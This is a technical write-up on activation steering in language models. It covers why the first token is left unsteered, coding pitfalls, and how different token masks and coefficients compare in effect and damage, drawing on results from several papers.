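### Why activation addition leaves the first token alone

Activation addition adds its vectors at the front of the prompt, but it never edits the first token. Its two contrasting prompts begin with the same end-of-text token, and with causal attention, the activation at the first position depends only on the token there. That activation is therefore identical in both prompts at every layer, and the difference is zero. Turner and colleagues confirm this for the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, whose relative norm at position 0 stays at zero.

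The same reasoning applies to any opening the two prompts share. One of their pairs is "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Both begin with the end-of-text token and "I", so the first nonzero difference is at the third position. If both prompts used the same chat template, the difference would also be zero at every template token before the user's words.

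A simplified example in the paper does edit the first token. It adds the activations for "wedding" to the prompt "I love dogs" and treats the opposing prompt as having no tokens, so nothing cancels the end-of-text activation. In practice, even an empty prompt would contain that token, so the difference at the first token would be zero. Code that skipped the subtraction would add the token's activation to itself. This would make the activation longer without changing its direction, so normalisation would remove most of the immediate effect.

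Methods that use one vector for every token don't have this protection. A difference in mean activations taken at the end of a text is not zero, and the code adds it wherever the mask is 1. A vector stored as a bias in the model's weights, as in Li and colleagues' published Llama 2 model, has no mask, so it is added to every token.

### Leaving the first token out in code

The steering-vectors library steers the first token by default, but a user can exclude it by setting a minimum token index. The prompt-only method of Bao and colleagues also steers the first token, and so does AxBench, according to its own description.

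Code that excludes the first token by skipping index 0 of every input to the layer will also skip every generated token when a KV cache is used, because each generated token has index 0 in its own forward pass. With a 20-token prompt and a 100-token answer, this code steers only 19 positions, all in the prompt, instead of the intended 118. Counting positions from the start of the text avoids this, as does skipping index 0 only during prefill.

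Batching can also move the first real token away from index 0. When software processes several prompts together, it often adds padding tokens to the left of the shorter ones so that they all end at the same position. In models that use a BOS token, the code can find it by its token ID. In models without one, the first word or template token may be the attention sink, so the code has to find the first token that isn't padding.

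### What a direct test would compare

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm of the first token's activation but did not measure how much damage steering it causes. The problems described here are therefore inferences from norms and from how attention works.

Bao and colleagues provide some evidence that steering the first token needn't do harm. On AxBench, their vectors for the first and last prompt tokens scored almost the same as vectors for the last two tokens on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B, and better on Gemma-2-9B (0.91 against 0.71). Even vectors trained for only the first two tokens scored between 0.65 and 0.91. However, they trained both the direction and the coefficient to suit the steered tokens, which isn't done with an ordinary difference in means. The comparison with the last two tokens also swaps one steered token for another, so it doesn't isolate the effect of steering the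 first.

Bao and colleagues also cite ZeroTuning, a 2026 method that changes the attention scores of the initial token to improve a model's performance. Intervening on the first token may therefore help, at least when a researcher tunes the change carefully.

A cleaner test would steer the full sequence with the same vector, with and without the first token, and search for the best coefficient in each case. It would use both constant addition and a rule that scales with the norm. If the estimates above are right, leaving out the first token in Llama and Qwen should matter little for constant addition but a lot for the scaled rule. For Gemma, the norms give no clear prediction.

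## Whether fewer steered tokens do less damage at equal effect

Switching from steering every token to steering one, with the coefficient fixed, changes where the vector is added and also greatly reduces the total amount added. If the answers become more fluent, the new position may be better, or there may simply be less steering.

At a fixed coefficient, steering fewer tokens will usually do less damage. The choice of mask depends on whether it still does less damage when the steering effect is equally strong.

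### Comparing masks at equal effect

Let $E_m(c)$ be the effect of steering with mask $m$ and coefficient $c$, such as the share of answers that show the behaviour. Let $D_m(c)$ be the damage, such as the points lost on an exam. A fair test picks a target effect $e$, finds the coefficient at which each mask reaches it, and compares the damage there:

$$E_m(c_m) = e, \qquad \text{compare } D_m(c_m) \text{ across masks}$$

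Suppose that at a coefficient of 2, steering the full sequence makes 80% of answers cheerful and lowers the exam score by 10 points, while steering only the last prompt token makes 20% cheerful and lowers the score by 1 point. These results don't show which mask is better, because they compare the damage at different levels of cheerfulness. Steering only the last prompt token may need a coefficient of 12 to make 80% of answers cheerful, and at that strength it may lower the score by 4 points or by 15.

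A researcher can also limit the damage and compare the effects, as Herbster and colleagues did by requiring every setting to keep at least 90% of the model's coherence. Either way, the researcher needs to test coefficients close enough together to find a match. Zhu and Zhu's coefficients were a factor of ten apart. Their rule for trading steered positions for strength gives only a starting point, because it holds for one query at a time.

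Some masks may not reach the target effect at any coefficient, in which case they can be compared only at weaker effects. The effect and the damage should also be measured on the same kind of prompt. Prompt-only vectors that steer well on short questions can have little effect on long ones, so accuracy on a long exam prompt may be high only because the steering has stopped working.

### The coefficient at which answers break

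Gao and colleagues found the smallest coefficient at which each of four masks left most answers corrupted or incoherent, which allows a first comparison of the masks. They used difference-in-means vectors for AxBench concepts and answers of at most 32 tokens.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
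| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |

The total amount of steering does not explain these numbers. With a 20-token prompt, steering every prompt token at strength 5 adds 100 units of the vector in total. Steering the 31 generated tokens that the model processes adds 1,550 units at strength 50 on Gemma and 2,480 units at strength 80 on Llama. The answer can therefore receive roughly 15 to 25 times as much steering as the prompt before the text breaks down.

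This suggests that the prompt is more sensitive to steering, which is consistent with the argument for leaving the model's record of the question unaltered. It also fits Bao and colleagues' finding that whole-prompt vectors had the lowest overall scores.

Steering the prompt and the answer together seems to do more harm than expected from steering each alone. If the damage from each added up, Gemma should break at a coefficient of about 4.5, since $1/5 + 1/50 = 1/4.5$, and Llama at about 4.7. Both broke at 3. The thresholds are rough, so this is only a hint, but it fits Belitsky and colleagues' warning that edits accumulate.

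The table does not show which mask does less damage at equal effect, because it gives the coefficient at which each mask fails but not the one at which it starts to work. Suppose a concept appeared in half of all answers at a coefficient of 1 for the whole prompt and 10 for the generated tokens. Both masks would then fail on Gemma at five times their working strength, and neither would be safer. Gao and colleagues used the thresholds to set a separate range of coefficients for each mask, and divided each range into 25 steps.

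The short answers probably make generated-token steering look less damaging than it would be in longer ones. In a 500-token answer, the vector would act on 499 generated tokens instead of 31, with many more chances to start a loop. The thresholds for steering the prompt should depend less on answer length, because the number of steered tokens stays the same. A model may also lose abilities such as arithmetic long before its text turns into nonsense, so these coefficients are upper limits, not safe settings.

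### What very strong steering does

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out what happens as the coefficient grows. They proved that if the code adds a nonzero vector at every position, the model's predictions eventually stop depending on the prompt. Written for one position, with $c$ as the coefficient, the limit is

$$\text{logits} \;\to\; W\,\mathrm{LN}(v) \qquad \text{as } c \to \infty$$

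Logits are the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token, $W$ is the matrix that produces them, and LN is the normalisation step before it. The proof has three steps:

1. The vector $c\,v$ passes through the later layers unchanged, because each layer only adds to the residual stream.
2. Each layer normalises its input before using it, so what the later layers add stays bounded however large $c$ becomes.
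3. The final normalisation divides by the length of the whole sum. As $c$ grows, $c\,v$ makes up nearly all of that length, and everything the model knew about the prompt shrinks towards zero.

In their experiments, the most probable tokens at a coefficient of 200 were words related to the concept, such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy.

The same reasoning shows how other masks would fail in the limit:

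| Tokens steered | Behaviour at a very large coefficient |
|---|---|
| Every token | Every prediction uses the same probabilities, whatever the prompt |
| All generated tokens | The first word is normal, and every later prediction uses the same probabilities |
| All prompt tokens | The vector sets the first word, and later words can read the prompt's content only in the layers below the edit |
| Last prompt token | The vector sets the first word, but the rest of the prompt stays readable in every layer |

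At infinite steering strength, masks that continue through the answer end in repetition, because each prediction draws from the same few words. Steering a single token can ruin a word, but the model can still recover. Nobody steers at infinite strength, but this limit indicates what kind of failure to expect as the coefficient rises.

### Small coefficients and the cost of concentrating them

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also studied weak steering, using a simplified model that stores one vector for each context and has no attention. They measured damage as the rise in cross-entropy, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the true next token. For a small coefficient,

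$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(c) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} K c^2$$

The constant $K$ depends on the vector. Each token's score is the log of how many times more likely it is in texts with the concept than in texts without it. $K$ is the variance of these scores among the tokens the model might write next, averaged over contexts. It is zero only if the vector favours all the likely tokens equally, in which case steering changes nothing.

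Doubling a small coefficient therefore quadruples the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested real models on a million tokens of web text and found the predicted U-shaped curve around zero. At large coefficients, the loss levelled off, as the limit implies.

The quadratic rule suggests that steering fewer tokens does more damage at equal effect. Suppose steering ten tokens at a strength of 0.1 has the same effect as steering one token at a strength of 1, and the damage from separate edits adds up. Steering the ten tokens then does $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1$ units of damage, while steering the one token does $1^2 = 1$ unit, ten times as much.

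That calculation ignores attention and assumes that an edit has the same effect at every token. Steering a few tokens could still do less damage if the behaviour continues once started, because it would then need much less steering in total. Refusal seems to continue this way, but a topic unrelated to the question probably does not, so whether steering fewer tokens does less damage may depend on the behaviour.

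Their theory also shows why a researcher has to measure the effect at several coefficients. In the simplified model, as the coefficient increases, the probability of most words related to the concept rises, peaks and then falls as probability concentrates on a few words. Gao and colleagues saw a similar pattern in whole answers. As they raised the coefficient, the concept appeared more often and then less often, while the share of corrupted answers kept rising. Two coefficients can therefore produce the same effect, and the fair comparison uses the lower one.

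Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the coefficient in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest coefficient that doesn't make the output clearly degenerate, then searches below it for the coefficient that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. Doing this separately for each mask would allow the masks to be compared at equal damage. Gao and colleagues' thresholds roughly correspond to the first step.

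### Steering tokens at random

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the vector has to act on every token. Their token-level method adds the vector to each token with probability $p$, so it steers every token at $p = 1$ and about half of them at $p = 0.5$.

The steering vectors were built from the ten sparse autoencoder features that best separated texts with the target property from texts without it. One task was to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B continue toxic text less toxically, and another was to make them continue neutral text fearfully or sadly. Classifiers scored the continuations, which were at most 128 tokens long.

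On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering every token. On the emotion tasks, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. The table shows the results for Gemma. Both scores are changes in the classifier's probability.

| Probability of steering each token | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
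| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 50% of tokens instead of 90% kept nine-tenths of the reduction in toxicity but less than half of the gain in fear. A toxicity score can't fall below zero, so extra steering stops helping sooner for toxicity than for fear.

In the toxicity test on Gemma, perplexity and repetition both rose with $p$, so steering fewer tokens did less damage. This is close to a comparison at equal effect, since $p = 0.5$ reduced toxicity almost as much as $p = 0.9$. For fear, the text was presumably more fluent with fewer steered tokens partly because the steering was weaker.

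Even the toxicity result doesn't show that skipping tokens is better than steering all of them more gently, because Eshraghi and colleagues didn't compare the two at the same effect. They chose the coefficient with every token steered, just below the point where perplexity climbed sharply, and kept it for every value of $p$. Almost any reduction in steering would therefore have improved fluency. In the same search, the effect levelled off as the coefficient rose, so steering every token at a lower coefficient might also have kept most of the effect and improved fluency.

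They also searched for the best coefficient for fear at each value of $p$, while limiting the loss of fluency. The best coefficient tended to rise as $p$ fell, and they describe strength and frequency as interchangeable ways to get the same change in behaviour. If so, steering fewer tokens mostly means steering each one more strongly, and does not reduce the total steering needed.

All the main experiments used three safeguards. After adding the vector, the code rescales each activation to its original length, limits how far it can point along the vector, and penalises repeated words when choosing the next token. In a test on Gemma, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third of its previous level. The results may not carry over to plain addition, which has none of these safeguards.

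Steering random tokens is also a useful control for methods that choose their tokens deliberately, such as *VERS*, which steers only paragraph breaks. To test whether the choice matters, a researcher could steer the same number of random tokens with the same vector. If random tokens work equally well, the gain comes from steering less often.

### Why the block results mislead

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested a block-level method, which steers a window of 32 or 64 tokens at the start. For each answer, it steers the whole window with probability $p$ and otherwise steers nothing. They describe the window as part of the prompt, but they count steered tokens as a share of the generated text, and those shares are consistent with steering the start of answers that are a little over 100 tokens long.

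At the same value of $p$, the block method had a weaker effect than steering random tokens, especially on emotions. But at $p = 0.5$, half of the block method's answers receive no steering, which pulls its average effect towards zero, so the weaker effect does not show that the opening is a poor place to steer. The unsteered answers also lower the average perplexity, which makes the method seem to damage each steered answer less than it does.

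The next table compares three settings on Gemma in which the code steered a similar share of the generated tokens.

| Method | Answers with any steering | Generated tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens, $p = 0.3$ | nearly all | 28.7% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| First 64 tokens, $p = 0.5$ | about 50% | 26.1% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| First 32 tokens, $p = 0.9$ | about 90% | 27.4% | 0.230 | 0.070 |

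Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that no single ranking of the methods holds across both tasks. Each method either ranks first or second on one task and last on the other, or falls in between. But matching the number of steered tokens doesn't solve the problem with the coin, because the block method still concentrates its steered tokens in fewer answers.

Dividing each block score by $p$ gives a rough estimate of the effect on the answers that did receive steering. With the 32-token window, the estimated drop in toxicity is 0.20 to 0.26 across the five values of $p$, close to the 0.263 from steering 90% of all tokens at random. The estimated gain in fear is only 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.251 from the same random steering. With the 64-token window, the estimated gain in fear is 0.10 to 0.18.

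Steering the first 32 tokens thus seems to achieve most of the available reduction in toxicity, while fear needs continued steering. This fits the idea that steering a short span is enough when the text already written sustains the behaviour. A model that has begun a polite continuation will probably stay polite, whereas one that has written a few fearful sentences can still end without fear. A direct test would remove the coin flip and steer the opening of every answer.

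### Full-sequence steering at half strength

Bao and colleagues found that full-sequence vectors ruined arithmetic, while prompt-only vectors preserved much more of it. To see how much of the difference came from steering strength, they scaled the full-sequence coefficients to 80% and 50% of their trained values. The table gives accuracy on the two short exams and the AxBench overall score when the prompt forbids the concept, for vectors trained with the simpler objective.

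| Model | Method | tinyMMLU, % correct | tinyGSM8K, % correct | Score when the prompt forbids the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | full sequence, 100% | 41.5 | 10.7 | 0.590 |
| Gemma-2-2B | full sequence, 80% | 40.8 | 16.7 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2-2B | full sequence, 50% | 50.8 | 33.6 | 0.095 |
| Gemma-2-2B | prompt only | 52.9 | 50.5 | 0.427 |
| Gemma-2-9B | full sequence, 100% | 54.2 | 8.6 | 0.791 |
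| Gemma-2-9B | full sequence, 80% | 67.2 | 32.4 | 0.328 |
| Gemma-2-9B | full sequence, 50% | 71.4 | 75.2 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-2-9B | prompt only | 55.4 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | full sequence, 100% | 41.1 | 6.6 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | full sequence, 80% | 51.5 | 32.7 | 0.665 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | full sequence, 50% | 62.7 | 82.0 | 0.149 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | prompt only | 58.4 | 78.2 | 0.707 |

Halving the coefficient restored most of the lost arithmetic accuracy on the two larger models. On Qwen, accuracy rose from 6.6% to 82.0%, slightly above the 78.2% for prompt-only steering. On Gemma-2-9B, the half-strength vectors beat prompt-only steering on both exams. On Gemma-2-2B they did worse, scoring 33.6% in arithmetic against 50.5%. With the preference objective, prompt-only steering still scored higher in arithmetic on all three models, though by less than 2 points on Qwen. Comparing the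 methods only at full strength would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm of steering every token.

Bao and colleagues reply that the half-strength vectors barely steer when the prompt opposes them. On Qwen, their score against hostile prompts fell from 0.914 to 0.149, while prompt-only vectors scored 0.707. Lowering the coefficient thus improves accuracy but reduces resistance to hostile prompts, and prompt-only steering offers a better combination of the two.

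The table allows a rough comparison at equal effect. For each model, linear interpolation between the 80% and 100% rows estimates the coefficient at which a full-sequence vector would match the prompt-only score against hostile prompts, and its accuracy at that coefficient.

| Model | Matching coefficient | tinyMMLU, full sequence | tinyMMLU, prompt only | tinyGSM8K, full sequence | tinyGSM8K, prompt only |
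|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 89% | about 41 | 52.9 | about 14 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | about 60 | 55.4 | about 19 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83% | about 50 | 58.4 | about 28 | 78.2 |

At equal resistance, prompt-only steering preserves far more arithmetic accuracy than full-sequence steering on every model. With the preference objective, the same calculation gives arithmetic accuracies of about 10% to 21% for full-sequence steering and 50% to 79% for prompt-only steering. The multiple-choice results are closer, and full-sequence steering does better on Gemma-2-9B.

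This is the best available evidence that steering fewer tokens can do less damage at equal effect, but the match is imperfect. The effect was measured on short prompts that forbid the concept, and the damage on long exam prompts. Bao and colleagues report steering scores on the long arithmetic prompts only for full-strength vectors, so the effect can't be matched on the prompts where they measured the damage. The Qwen result is the most convincing because the prompt-only vectors still worked on long prompts there, while they hardly steered the Gemma models.

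They also varied the coefficient only for full-sequence vectors. Each prompt-only result is a single point, so it isn't clear how much accuracy a weaker prompt-only vector would recover, or how much resistance a stronger one would gain. The choice of target doesn't obviously favour either method. A user who never tries to suppress the concept may not care about resistance, and half-strength full-sequence vectors might serve that user well. The half-strength vectors' scores on ordinary instructions would show whether they do.

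The results also vary more between concepts with prompt-only steering. On Qwen, the standard deviation of tinyMMLU accuracy across concepts was 16.4 points for prompt-only steering and 3.9 for half-strength full-sequence steering. Some prompt-only vectors must therefore do much more damage than average, so it makes sense to test each one before using it.

### Damage that fluency scores miss

Exams and perplexity do not catch every kind of damage. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models as they summarized chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used difference-in-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability, with coefficients from −5 to 5. They varied the steering strength but did not compare sets of tokens, so their results show how damage grows with strength.

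The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability well at moderate strength. Beyond a coefficient of about 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as cheerful details that were not in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector, as expected in the limit of strong steering. They invented facts more often when steered for sentiment than for readability, which concerns style more than content.

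Fluency measures could easily miss the first stage, because an invented sentence can be grammatical. Gao and colleagues' threshold would also miss it, since it counts only corrupted or incoherent answers. Researchers who compare masks by fluency alone may therefore choose a coefficient at which the model already misreports its source.

Damage also depended on the behaviour. Steering towards toxicity had little effect below a coefficient of 2, probably because safety training counteracted it, but quality was already falling above 1. No coefficient gave a strong effect with little damage. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones, so a mask that seems too damaging on a 1-billion-parameter model may be acceptable on a larger one.

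Braun and colleagues also found that they could use a smaller coefficient, without changing which tokens they steered, by asking for the behaviour in the prompt as well. On Gemma 12B, steering alone needed a coefficient of about 1.5 to shift the average sentiment by roughly 0.5, but a coefficient of 0.5 was enough with a matching instruction. If the quadratic rule for small coefficients held at these strengths, a coefficient one-third as large would do about one-ninth of the damage. Prompting alone had a negligible effect on quality, though a user can contradict the instruction.

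Summaries would also be a good test of the argument for leaving the prompt unsteered, because the article is in the prompt and every claim in the summary can be checked against it. A researcher could steer sentiment with each mask, raise the coefficient until the summaries were equally positive, and count the invented facts. If leaving the article unsteered helps the model summarize it accurately, generated-token steering should produce fewer inventions than full-sequence steering. If the inventions come from steering each new word towards positive sentiment, the two should produce about the same number, and only stopping the steering early should help.
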